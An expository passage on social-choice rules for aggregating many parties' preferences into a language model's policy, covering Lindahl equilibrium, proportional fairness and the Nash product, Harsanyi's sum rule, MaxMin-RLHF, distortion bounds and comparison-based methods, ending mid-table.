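A model's policy can't be divided among people. If the model answers A 60% of the time, it does so for everybody, including people who would pay to avoid A. Unlike an ordinary market, a market for something shared has to give everyone the same thing and let prices differ from person to person. Duncan Foley described such a market in 1970 and named its equilibrium after Erik Lindahl, who had proposed something similar for taxes in 1919.

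Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, define it for a lottery $x$, which gives alternative $a$ the probability $x(a)$. There are $n$ parties with a budget of $1/n$ each, and party $i$ pays a personal price $p_i(a)$ per unit of probability on $a$. The lottery and prices form a Lindahl equilibrium if:

1. Each party can afford the lottery, so $\sum_a p_i(a)x(a)\le 1/n$.
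2. No other purchase within its budget would give the party more utility.
3. The parties' prices for each alternative add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the alternative has positive probability.

The third condition keeps an alternative out of the lottery unless the parties together are willing to cover its full cost.

Proportional fairness is a condition on the lottery alone. It comes from Frank Kelly's work in the 1990s on sharing capacity in communication networks. Writing $v_i(a)$ for party $i$'s utility from $a$ and $v_i(x)$ for its expected utility from the lottery, $x$ is proportionally fair if

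$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{v_i(a)}{v_i(x)}\le 1\quad\text{for every alternative } a.$$

Switching to $a$ would multiply the parties' utilities by the ratios in this sum. The condition therefore rules out any switch that would raise utilities by any percentage on average. If the condition holds for every alternative, it also holds for every lottery $y$, because $v_i(y)$ is an average of the $v_i(a)$.

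According to a theorem that Cookson and colleagues call folklore, a lottery is a Lindahl equilibrium exactly when it is proportionally fair, and exactly when it has the largest Nash product. They assume that utilities are never negative (costs need separate treatment) and that every party values at least one alternative. The proof has three steps.

*The largest product implies proportional fairness.* Let $x$ have the largest product. Every $v_i(x)$ is then positive, since a lottery over everyone's favourites already has a positive product. Shift a small probability $\varepsilon$ from $x$ as a whole to $a$. Party $i$'s utility becomes $v_i(x)+\varepsilon\,(v_i(a)-v_i(x))$, so at $\varepsilon=0$ the sum of the logarithms changes at the rate

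$$\sum_i\frac{v_i(a)-v_i(x)}{v_i(x)}=\sum_i\frac{v_i(a)}{v_i(x)}-n.$$

At a maximum this can't be positive. Dividing by $n$ gives the condition.

*A proportionally fair lottery has the largest Nash product.* If $x$ is proportionally fair, the ratios $v_i(y)/v_i(x)$ average at most 1 for any other lottery $y$. The geometric mean of these ratios is never more than their average, so their product is also at most 1, and $y$ has no larger Nash product than $x$.

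*Proportional fairness and Lindahl equilibrium coincide.* If $x$ is proportionally fair, set $p_i(a)=\frac{v_i(a)}{n\,v_i(x)}$. The lottery then costs party $i$ exactly $1/n$. Every alternative the party values gives it the same utility per unit of money, so it can't do better with its budget. For each alternative, the parties' prices add up to at most 1 by proportional fairness. They add up to exactly 1 for any alternative in use, because the average of these totals, weighted by the probabilities $x(a)$, is 1 and none of them exceeds 1. Conversely, in any Lindahl equilibrium, party $i$ could spend its whole budget on $a$ and get $\frac{v_i(a)}{n\,p_i(a)}$, which is at most $v_i(x)$ by condition 2. So $p_i(a)\ge\frac{v_i(a)}{n\,v_i(x)}$, and adding this up over the parties gives proportional fairness, since the prices total at most 1.

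When parties differ in size, the weights $w_i$ replace $1/n$ throughout. The market for divided goods is a special case in which each alternative is a complete list of who gets what.

A language model answers many prompts, so an "alternative" should be a complete plan that fixes an answer to every prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and one party wants A on both while the other wants B on both. The first party gets 90% of its utility from the first prompt, and the second party gets 90% from the second. If a developer maximised the product separately on each prompt, the model would flip a coin both times, and each party would get half its best possible utility. Maximising the product over whole plans gives A on the first prompt and B on the second, so each party gets 90%.

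### What a group can be sure of

The core makes the idea of pooled influence precise. A group $S$ of the $n$ parties has a share $|S|/n$ of the influence. Suppose it can leave the common arrangement and get a lottery $y$ of its choice with probability $|S|/n$, and nothing of value otherwise. A lottery $x$ is in the core if no group could make some member better off and no member worse off by leaving. In symbols, no $S$ and $y$ satisfy $\frac{|S|}{n}v_i(y)\ge v_i(x)$ for everyone in $S$ with a strict inequality for someone.

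Proportionally fair lotteries are always in the core. If such a lottery $x$ were outside it, some group $S$ would have an alternative $y$ with $v_i(y)/v_i(x)\ge n/|S|$ for every member, strictly for at least one. The members' ratios would then add up to more than $n$, so the average over all $n$ parties would exceed 1, which proportional fairness rules out.

A guarantee for single parties follows in the same way. No term in the average is negative, so each $v_i(a)/v_i(x)$ is at most $n$, and every party gets at least $1/n$ of its best possible utility. (All of this counts utility from zero, so the guarantee is only as meaningful as the zero.)

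In the example with 60, 30 and 10 people, the other two rules both produce outcomes outside the core. Under the sum rule, the minority group of 30 gets nothing, although it could secure 0.3. Under the worst-off rule, the majority group of 60 gets a third, although it could secure 0.6.

If we add a compromise answer D that everyone values at 1/2, the ratios for D under the 60/30/10 policy are 0.5/0.6, 0.5/0.3 and 0.5/0.1. Weighted by group size, they average 1.5, so the policy is no longer proportionally fair.

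| Rule | Policy | Group of 60 | Group of 30 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | D 80%, A 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst-off | always D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Compared with 60/30/10, the product's new policy leaves the largest group's utility unchanged and quadruples the smallest group's. The group of 60 is exactly at its guaranteed level and both minorities are above theirs, even though the model now never gives B or C. Proportional influence therefore guarantees each group a minimum utility, but it does not require the model to give each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size.

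At the Lindahl prices, the three groups pay 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 per unit of probability on D, for a total of 1. The group of 60 also pays the full price of A. With 80% on D and 20% on A, the groups spend 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which equal their budgets.

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study votes in which each person either likes or dislikes each outcome, so that a person's utility is the probability of an outcome they like. They prove a further guarantee, that if all members of a group $S$ like the same outcome, their average utility under the Nash rule is at least $|S|/n$, even if they disagree about other outcomes. Proportional fairness applied to the shared outcome gives $\sum_{i\in S}1/v_i(x)\le n$. By Cauchy's inequality, this sum times $\sum_{i\in S}v_i(x)$ is at least $|S|^2$. So the members' utilities add up to at least $|S|^2/n$, and dividing by $|S|$ gives the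 result.

Aziz and colleagues also show that, under the worst-off rule, your vote changes nothing if someone with exactly your preferences has already voted. Under the Nash rule, voting always makes you strictly better off unless you were already certain to get an outcome you like.

The worst-off rule can even reduce a group's share when its members agree. Suppose the first of three people likes only A, the second only B and the third only C. The worst-off rule gives each outcome a third, so the second and third people have two-thirds between them. If the third person then switches to liking only B, the rule gives A and B half each, so the pair's share falls to a half. The Nash rule gives the pair two-thirds in both cases. More generally, when a society splits into camps that like none of each other's outcomes, the Nash rule gives each camp a share proportional to its size, and changes in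 preferences within one camp have no effect on the others.

Meeting these guarantees means giving up some total utility. In random simulated votes with 3 to 20 people and 3 to 20 outcomes, Aziz and colleagues found that the Nash rule averaged between 88% and 98% of the highest possible total. The lowest figure in any single vote was about 70%. Random likes and dislikes aren't much like real disagreements, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

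### Does proportionality single out the product?

The core by itself does not single out the Nash product. When two people make a shared choice, the core contains every Pareto optimal outcome in which both get at least half of their best possible utility. If the cake example is treated as a shared choice between complete divisions, Bob could get anything from half the chocolate cake to all of it. The Nash product gives him all of it, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's equal-fractions rule gives him two-thirds.

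Lindahl equilibrium may not single out the Nash outcome either. The theorem depends on condition 2 letting a party compare the lottery with everything its budget could buy, even a purchase whose probabilities add up to more than 1. Such a purchase would make sense if the party were buying cake, but probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore require that purchases add up to at most 1. Under their definition there can be many Lindahl equilibria, and the Nash outcome is one of them. With two parties, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes described above. Ann can therefore defend taking half the chocolate cake by the same market reasoning that Bob uses to claim all of it. She might say that the peanut butter cake is no use to him, so only the chocolate one is in dispute.

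Some rules maximise a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$ over people, for some increasing function $f$. The sum rule does this with $f(u)=u$, and the Nash rule does it with $f(u)=\log u$. In 2002, Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong showed the stronger result that, among these rules, only the Nash rule always gives people with identical preferences a share at least as large as their proportion of the population.

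The reason is easy to see when $f$ is smooth. Let three groups make up shares $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ of the population, each valuing only its own answer. Each answer's probability must be at least its group's share, and the probabilities and shares both add up to 1, so each probability equals the corresponding share. At the maximum, moving a little probability between the first two answers makes no difference to first order, so $s_1f'(s_1)=s_2f'(s_2)$. The same holds for any two shares that add up to less than 1, and any other two can each be compared with a third that is small enough. So $sf'(s)$ is a constant $k$, and $f(s)$ is $k\log s$ plus a constant.

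This is a good reason to choose the product if one wants a rule of this form, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of methods. Aziz and colleagues discuss one called the conditional utilitarian rule. Each person controls an equal share of the probability and gives it to whichever of their liked outcomes has the most support among everyone else. This rule meets the same proportional guarantee and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but its result is sometimes not Pareto optimal.

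### Why people would pay in

In *Funding Public Projects*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) give a different reason to want proportional influence, which is that people may decline to take part without it. Their opening example is an Italian programme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit of their choice. More than 10 million people used it in 2017, directing over 300 million euros. Each person can name only one organisation. Many would presumably be content with several, so the programme misses chances to fund organisations that more people would accept.

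Letting people list every organisation they approve of would fix that, given a good rule for turning the lists into spending. The sum rule would send all the money to the organisation with the most approvals, so anyone who thought that organisation worthless would do better not to contribute. Brandl and colleagues propose the Nash product instead, with each person's utility weighted by the size of their contribution.

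They give an example with two people who contribute 1 each. The first values only project $a$. The second gets a utility of 1 from each unit spent on $a$ and 3 from each unit spent on $b$. The sum rule spends all the money on $b$, including the first person's share. The Nash rule spends 1.5 on $a$ and 0.5 on $b$, which can be divided into individual contributions, with the first person paying 1 towards $a$ and the second paying 0.5 towards each project.

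Such a split always exists. Brandl and colleagues prove that under the Nash rule, each person's money can go entirely to projects they value, in proportion to the utility they get from each. This is again the Lindahl equilibrium, and the split shows what each party spends.

The main theorem of Brandl and colleagues is that, when people either approve of a project or don't, someone who adds one euro to the pool under the Nash rule raises spending on the projects they approve of by at least one euro. The worst-off rule does not guarantee this. If two people who each give 1 want $a$ and a third who gives 1 wants $b$, it spends 1.5 on each project, so the two supporters of $a$ put in 2 and get 1.5 back. Brandl and colleagues know of no other rule that always gives this incentive and is also Pareto optimal, but they could not prove that none exists.

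When people value projects to different degrees, the guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that contributors value what their contribution achieves at least as much as spending it on the acceptable project they value least. No Pareto optimal rule can promise everyone as much as they would get by funding their favourite alone. In one of the paper's examples, two people each value their own pet project at 1.2 and a shared compromise at 1. If they fund their pet projects, each gets 1.2, and if they pool the money on the compromise, each gets 2. Each would still prefer to fund their own pet project and let the other pay for the compromise.

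People can also gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose one party values A at 1, another values B at 1, and both value a compromise D at 0.8. With honest reports, the Nash rule always selects D. If the first party claims to value D at only 0.4, the rule gives A a probability of one-sixth and D the rest. The first party's true utility rises from 0.8 to about 0.83, and the other's falls to about 0.67. Brandl and colleagues set this problem aside because Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that every Pareto optimal rule except dictatorship has it. Setting it aside is reasonable when comparing the product with the sum, but less so when comparing the product with the conditional utilitarian rule.

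It's not obvious how much of the incentive argument applies to AI. Brandl and colleagues assume that contributions belong to the people who make them. Nobody owns a share of a language model's answers in this way, so the argument is most relevant where parties can withhold their contributions, for example if several organisations pay for a shared model or supply its preference data.

### Finding the policy

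The formula for the split also leads to a simple way to compute the result. Start with equal probabilities. In each round, every party divides its weight among the alternatives in proportion to the utility it currently gets from each, and the totals become the new probabilities:

$$x_{\text{new}}(a)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x(a)\,v_i(a)}{v_i(x)}.$$

In the example with the compromise answer, A, B, C and D start at 25% each. After one round they have 40%, 20%, 7% and 33%, and after two 42%, 16%, 3% and 38%. The process eventually settles at 20% for A and 80% for D.

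Thomas Cover found this procedure in 1984 while studying investment portfolios, but how quickly it converges remained unknown for decades. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2026) shows that after $t$ rounds with $m$ alternatives, the weighted sum of log utilities is within $\log(m)/t$ of its maximum. Renbo Zhao had reached the same bound in 2023 by a different method. With 1,000 alternatives and 1,000 rounds, the weighted geometric mean of the parties' utilities is within 0.7% of the best possible.

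An outcome whose Nash product is close to the maximum can be further from proportional fairness. For $n$ parties of equal weight, Kroer and Peters prove that if the average log utility is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best, the average ratio in the proportional fairness condition is at most $1+8n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With ten parties, 100 alternatives and 100,000 rounds, the geometric mean is within 0.005% of the best, but the bound on the average ratio is 1.54. A group could in principle use its share of influence to raise all its members' utilities by up to 54%. This is a worst case, and the procedure converges quickly in practice. Still, a developer who only knows that a model's product is nearly maximal can't infer that each group gets close to what it is due.

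The procedure also needs a list of alternatives and each party's utility for each one, but nobody can list all the responses a language model might give. Training would instead have to increase the same objective step by step. This amounts to rewarding the model with a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and repeatedly resetting party $i$'s weight to $w_i/V_i$, where $V_i$ is that party's current expected utility.

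Limits on how often an option may be used cause a more basic problem. Suppose three parties have equal weight. The first two both like A, the first also likes B, the second also likes C, and the third likes only D. Without a limit, the product gives A two-thirds of the probability and D one-third. If A is limited to 50%, the product gives A and D 50% each, so the first two parties lose and the third gains. But if the first two could direct two-thirds of the probability, in proportion to their combined influence, they would put 50% on A and about 8% each on B and C, and each would get 58% instead of 50%.

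This policy is outside the core as Kroer and Peters define it, where a group's share is an amount of probability that it can direct. It passes the earlier test, in which the group gets a complete policy of its own with probability 2/3. The best policy for the pair within the limit gives each of them 75%, and two-thirds of that is the 50% they already have, so the pair gains nothing by using its share. The results differ because the two tests define a share differently, but the definitions agree when there are no limits.

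The Lindahl equilibrium stays in the weak core even under the stricter definition, meaning that no group can make all its members better off. In this example it gives A 50%, B and C about 8% each and D 33%. Whether anyone could compute it efficiently for such problems had been an open question since 2016. Kroer and Peters found an efficient method, which optimises over what each party contributes to each option instead of over the totals alone. They tested it on real votes about city budgets, and the slowest case, with 14,897 voters and 134 projects in Warsaw, took under 14 minutes.

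## The case for rival rules

### Adding utilities and consistency under risk

The main argument for the sum rule is about consistency under risk. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too, and that society respects any preference everyone shares. He proved that society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights that don't depend on the options. The Nash product conflicts with the independence axiom, which requires that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

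*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. Let $(a,b)$ be an outcome worth $a$ to Ann and $b$ to Bob, and let $W$ be society's utility, with $W(0,0)=0$. One coin flip leads to $(a,b)$ or $(0,0)$, and another leads to $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$. In both flips, Ann has an even chance of $a$ or 0 and Bob has an even chance of $b$ or 0. Neither prefers one flip to the other, so society must rank the flips equally. Its utility for a flip is an expected value, so $W(a,b)=W(a,0)+W(0,b)$. For $a$ between 0 and 1, $(a,0)$ is exactly as good for both people as a lottery that gives $(1,0)$ with probability $a$ and $(0,0)$ otherwise, so $W(a,0)=a\,W(1,0)$. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Society's utility is therefore the weighted sum $w_1a+w_2b$, with $w_1=W(1,0)$ and $w_2=W(0,1)$.

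The Nash product violates the independence axiom. One example involves policies X and Z from the earlier comparison of the three rules, plus X′, the mirror image of X.

| Prospect | Party 1 | Party 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 4 | 4 | **16** |
| X | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Z or X′ by coin flip | 2.5 | 6.5 | 16.25 |
| X or X′ by coin flip | 5 | 5 | **25** |

The Nash product ranks Z above X, but mixing each with an even chance of X′ reverses the order. Suppose a coin toss decides whether X′ happens, and if it doesn't, a planner must choose between X and Z. Before the toss, the product ranks planning for X above planning for Z. If the toss then rules out X′, the product ranks Z above X, so the planner abandons the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. The sum rule ranks X higher both times.

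In the earlier example with two prompts, the best answer to one prompt under the product also depended on the answer to the other. Under the sum rule, a developer can settle each prompt separately.

One could restore independence by taking the expected value of the product instead of the product of the expected values, but this fails to respect unanimity. If A is worth (1, 0) and C is worth (0, 1), a coin flip between them has an expected product of 0. An option worth 0.4 to each party has a product of 0.16, so it would win, although both parties prefer the coin flip. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that any alternative to adding normalised utilities can lead a supposedly friendly AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. (CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is an idea of what humanity would want on reflection.) The warning applies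 to a system that itself obeys the expected utility axioms. A model that maximises the product of expected utilities gives up independence, but it always has a Pareto optimal policy.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle what the weights should be. The policy with the largest Nash product also maximises a weighted sum, in which party $m$'s weight is $1/V_m$. These weights change with the available options, whereas Harsanyi's have to stay fixed. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the ground that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want to maximise average utility. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so any weights can be built into the units. The theorem supports adding utilities, but adding them requires a common unit, which the theorem doesn't provide.

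Unanimity can also be a bad reason to choose an option when people agree only because their beliefs differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two people who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases by assuming that everyone has the same beliefs about probabilities, but people who disagree about an AI model's behaviour may well have different ones.

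### Whether a fair chance has value

Defenders of the product can reject independence for society's choices, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967. Suppose two people need a treatment and there is only one dose. If giving it to either person is equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. On this view, the lottery itself can be fair even though one person ends up with nothing. The product also ranks a coin flip between A and C above either answer alone, whereas the sum rule ranks all three equally.

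The difficulty is that once the coin lands on A, the product ranks a second toss above going ahead with A, and it would do so again after the second toss. Someone who values a fair chance must therefore stick to the original plan and count the chance as already given. This is easier for a language model than for a planner who recalculates after every event, because training fixes the probabilities and the model then samples from them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory. The independence objection does count against the product, but it is decisive only for people who think a fair chance has no value of its own.

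### Putting the worst-off first

The moral defence of the worst-off rule is that any other policy that would help the party at the bottom would leave someone else at that level or lower. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to language models. They first proved a lower bound on how badly a model trained on a single reward serves a particular group, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls. They therefore learned a separate reward for each group and maximised the lowest one.

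The method groups annotators without needing group labels in advance. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best explains their choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats. Each training update then improves the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the one trained with the worst-off rule wrote short, positive ones. A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators and judging the results. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 70% of the time when the two groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time when the minority was outnumbered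 ten to one.

For one pair of groups, the final models beat the original Tulu2 at these rates:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off rule | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The worst-off rule's annotators were evenly split, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the second group gains 8 points instead of 15. The first group did slightly better too, so these results don't show what happens when helping one group means hurting another. Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a model on the sum or the product of the separate rewards, so some or all of the improvement could have come from separating the groups rather than from the worst-off rule.

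Wojtowicz and colleagues later examined how much average utility is lost by protecting the worst-off when people do conflict. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language model responses, setting zero at the utility each person would get if the model chose at random between two responses. Some annotators ended up below zero under each of three rules: the sum rule, ordinary RLHF, and a rule that lets a randomly chosen person decide. The researchers then maximised the sum while keeping everyone at or above a minimum utility. Raising this floor as far as possible gives the worst-off rule. Average utility fell as the floor rose, and a small number of annotators accounted for the loss.

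Setting a floor is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. A developer can therefore protect these people without going nearly as far as the worst-off rule. This may be preferable, because in a group of 1,000, the worst-off rule allows any loss to 999 people for the smallest gain to the worst-off person, as long as the 999 remain better off than that person.

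Applying the worst-off rule also requires knowing who is worst off, which choices between responses don't reveal. If a developer adds 5 to every reward in one group's Bradley–Terry model, the model's predictions stay the same, but the group may no longer appear worst off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests using this kind of priority more narrowly, in judgments about harm. When people disagree strongly, all the weight might go to whoever objects most, partly because those most exposed to a harm tend to know more about it.

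### What comparisons alone can achieve

Some rules avoid utilities and work directly from people's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility this can lose. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half of the highest achievable average utility.

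They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which someone picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose what they value more. At $\beta=5$, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

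Some distortion is unavoidable. At $\beta=5$, suppose that about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special response, while the majority rejects it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits evenly, and a method that gets one comparison from each person cannot identify the special response. If there are many responses, the method will almost certainly miss the special one, whose average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

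Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 1.08 at $\beta=1$, 2.5 at $\beta=5$ and 5 at $\beta=10$. Nash learning from human feedback, the method named after the equilibrium, achieves exactly this bound with enough data. The proof replaces the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines. Let $L=1/4$ and $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\frac12)/\beta$. For differences $d$ between 0 and 1, $\sigma(\beta d)-\frac12$ is concave, so it lies between $\beta\ell d$ and $\beta Ld$. It follows that for any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

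$$\sigma(\beta(u-v))-\tfrac12\le\beta(Lu-\ell v).$$

If $u\ge v$, the upper line gives $\beta L(u-v)$, which is at most the right-hand side because $\ell\le L$. If $u<v$, the curve's symmetry and the lower line give $\beta\ell(u-v)$, which is also at most the right-hand side. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives $0\le L\,U_{\text{eq}}-\ell\,U_{\text{best}}$, where $U_{\text{eq}}$ and $U_{\text{best}}$ are the two policies' average utilities. So $U_{\text{best}}/U_{\text{eq}}$ is at most $L/\ell$, the bound above.

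RLHF does worse. For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, or twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially when the model has to stay close to where it started. For example, let $\beta=10$ and suppose that nearly everyone values responses a, b and c at 0.1, 0 and 1, while 2 people in 10,000 value only b, at 1. Almost nobody picks a or b over c, but because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does. If c appears in the data 100,000 times as often as a or b, comparisons with c determine the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. This wouldn't matter if the model could choose c, but if the starting model almost never gives c and training can't change that, RLHF chooses b over a, although a's average utility is 500 times higher.

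This extreme case depends on the data containing responses very different from those the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the starting model.

Low distortion is a guarantee by the sum rule's standard, so it offers minorities no more protection than that rule does.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups. Its method learns one policy whose answers may depend on which groups a user belongs to, and it achieves the same bound for every listed group at once, even when groups overlap. The data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest one. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08,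 compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The improvement depends on giving different people different answers, so the method doesn't help when everyone must receive the same one.

### Proportional shares without group labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality using comparisons alone. When two responses have almost equal support, a tiny shift in opinion completely reverses the policy under both RLHF and Nash learning. Kim and colleagues want a rule that satisfies four axioms:

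- *Monotonicity*: moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- *Pareto efficiency*: a response that everyone prefers to another is favoured over it.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each response's probability is at least some positive fraction $\alpha$ of the share of people who rank it first.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a limit, which depends on a group's size, on how much probability the group can win for its favourite by misreporting.

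Letting a randomly chosen person decide would satisfy all four, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to implement this rule. If half the population ranks a over b over c and the other half ranks c over b over a, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks b over a over c and half ranks c over a over b. But b is the favourite of half the people in the second population and of nobody in the first.

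The comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people who rank a given response first. These people pick it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed $u_i$, the response's lowest win rate against any other. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to $u_i$. With two responses, the probabilities match the population's split exactly, so a 70/30 split gives 70% and 30%. With $M$ responses, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$. Under Kim and colleagues' method, a group with share $w$ can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by lying.

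Proportionality conflicts with majority rule, because a response that beats every other by majority can't have all the probability if other people's favourites must have some. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from one principle to the other. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films:

| Method | Win rate against a random film | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
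| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| New method, fully proportional | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| New method, fully majoritarian | 77.8% | 0 |

They also trained the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. On questions about favourite colours, the proportional version beat the original model 62% of the time and had an $\alpha$ of 0.09. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, won 86% of the time and had an $\alpha$ of 0. On more realistic prompts the differences were smaller, partly because another language model had to judge which group each response suited.

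The method's main weakness is that it defines proportionality only by first choices. In the earlier example, groups of 60, 30 and 10 have favourites A, B and C, and all value the compromise D at 1/2. The lowest win rates for A, B, C and D are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so A gets 43% of the probability, B 21%, C 7% and D 29%. The groups' utilities are then about 0.57, 0.36 and 0.21. The Nash product gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which is better for every group. The method still satisfies Pareto efficiency as Kim and colleagues define it, because that axiom compares single responses and not lotteries.

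A developer can use the product to find this better policy only if they know each group's utilities, and groups may be hard to define. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that preferences change with context and that annotators with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply. They instead learn a small set of reward functions, weighted so that the share favouring each response matches the share of annotators who favour it. This describes the disagreement without naming any groups, but someone must still decide how to use the set.

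### Norms instead of preferences

All of these rules take preferences as their input. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this is a mistake, because the preferences developers collect may not measure what matters. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Averaging their answers is a reasonable way to estimate enjoyment, but a poor way to decide whether the model should generate them. Annotators in RLHF often judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves. If most of them overlook some kind of discrimination, combining their judgments will reproduce the oversight.

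The paper also objects on practical grounds to a single powerful system that maximises humanity's combined preferences. The calculation would be intractable, developers would have little incentive to build such a system impartially, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. The alternative is many systems, each following norms for its role that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Copyright holders might be able to veto copying, no matter how many users would enjoy the results.

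People may fail to agree on norms too. The paper suggests that systems could follow norms people would hypothetically accept, and that each party can use its own norms where a system has little effect on outsiders. It also predicts that people will agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. That seems plausible for broad rules such as a ban on helping with violence, but less so for the disputed cases that make a combining rule necessary. Predicting a hypothetical agreement also requires some account of what a fair agreement is, and the Nash product is one candidate. The objection therefore weakens the case for using raw preference data more than the case for the product, which could still help people choose between proposed norms.

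### What each rule has to assume

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of statement about welfare. A level comparison states that one person is at least as well off in one situation as another person is in another. A unit comparison states how large one person's gain is relative to another's. A zero comparison states whether a person's welfare is above, at or below zero. The table shows which of these each rule needs when parties' utilities are expected values. Comparison-based rules need none of them to produce a policy, but the bounds on distortion assume comparable units, because average utility is meaningless without them.

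| Rule | What must be meaningful | Changes that never affect the choice | Needs each party's utilities separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Comparable units | Adding a constant to one party's utilities; multiplying everyone's by the same positive number | No, averages are enough |
| Worst-off rule | Comparable levels | Adding the same constant to everyone's utilities; multiplying everyone's by the same positive number | Yes |
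| Nash product | A zero for each party | Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number | Yes |
| Comparison-based rules | None of these | Any relabelling of utilities that leaves people's choices the same | No |

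## Where each party's zero lies

To use the Nash product, a developer must know how far each policy raises each party above its zero, and comparisons between responses don't contain this information. Adding a constant $c$ to all of a party's rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Bradley–Terry formula by $e^c$, which cancels, so no amount of comparison data can determine the constant. A party with rewards of 1 and 2 for two responses may therefore like both or dislike both. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that for reward models in general, training on comparisons shows which of two responses should score higher but not whether either is good.

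The sum rule ignores such constants, a property that *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls zero independence.

### The same constant for everyone

Zhong and colleagues add one positive constant, $C_0$, to every party's rewards so that every utility is positive. They assume that the reward without $C_0$ has a known maximum absolute value, and they set $C_0$ above it. They acknowledge that different constants may select different policies, and their guarantees apply only to the constant the developer has fixed.

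Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to one party and 1 to the other, and a second outcome is worth 4 to each. Which one the Nash product selects can depend on where each party's zero lies.

| Added to every utility | Product for (10, 1) | Product for (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | **16** |
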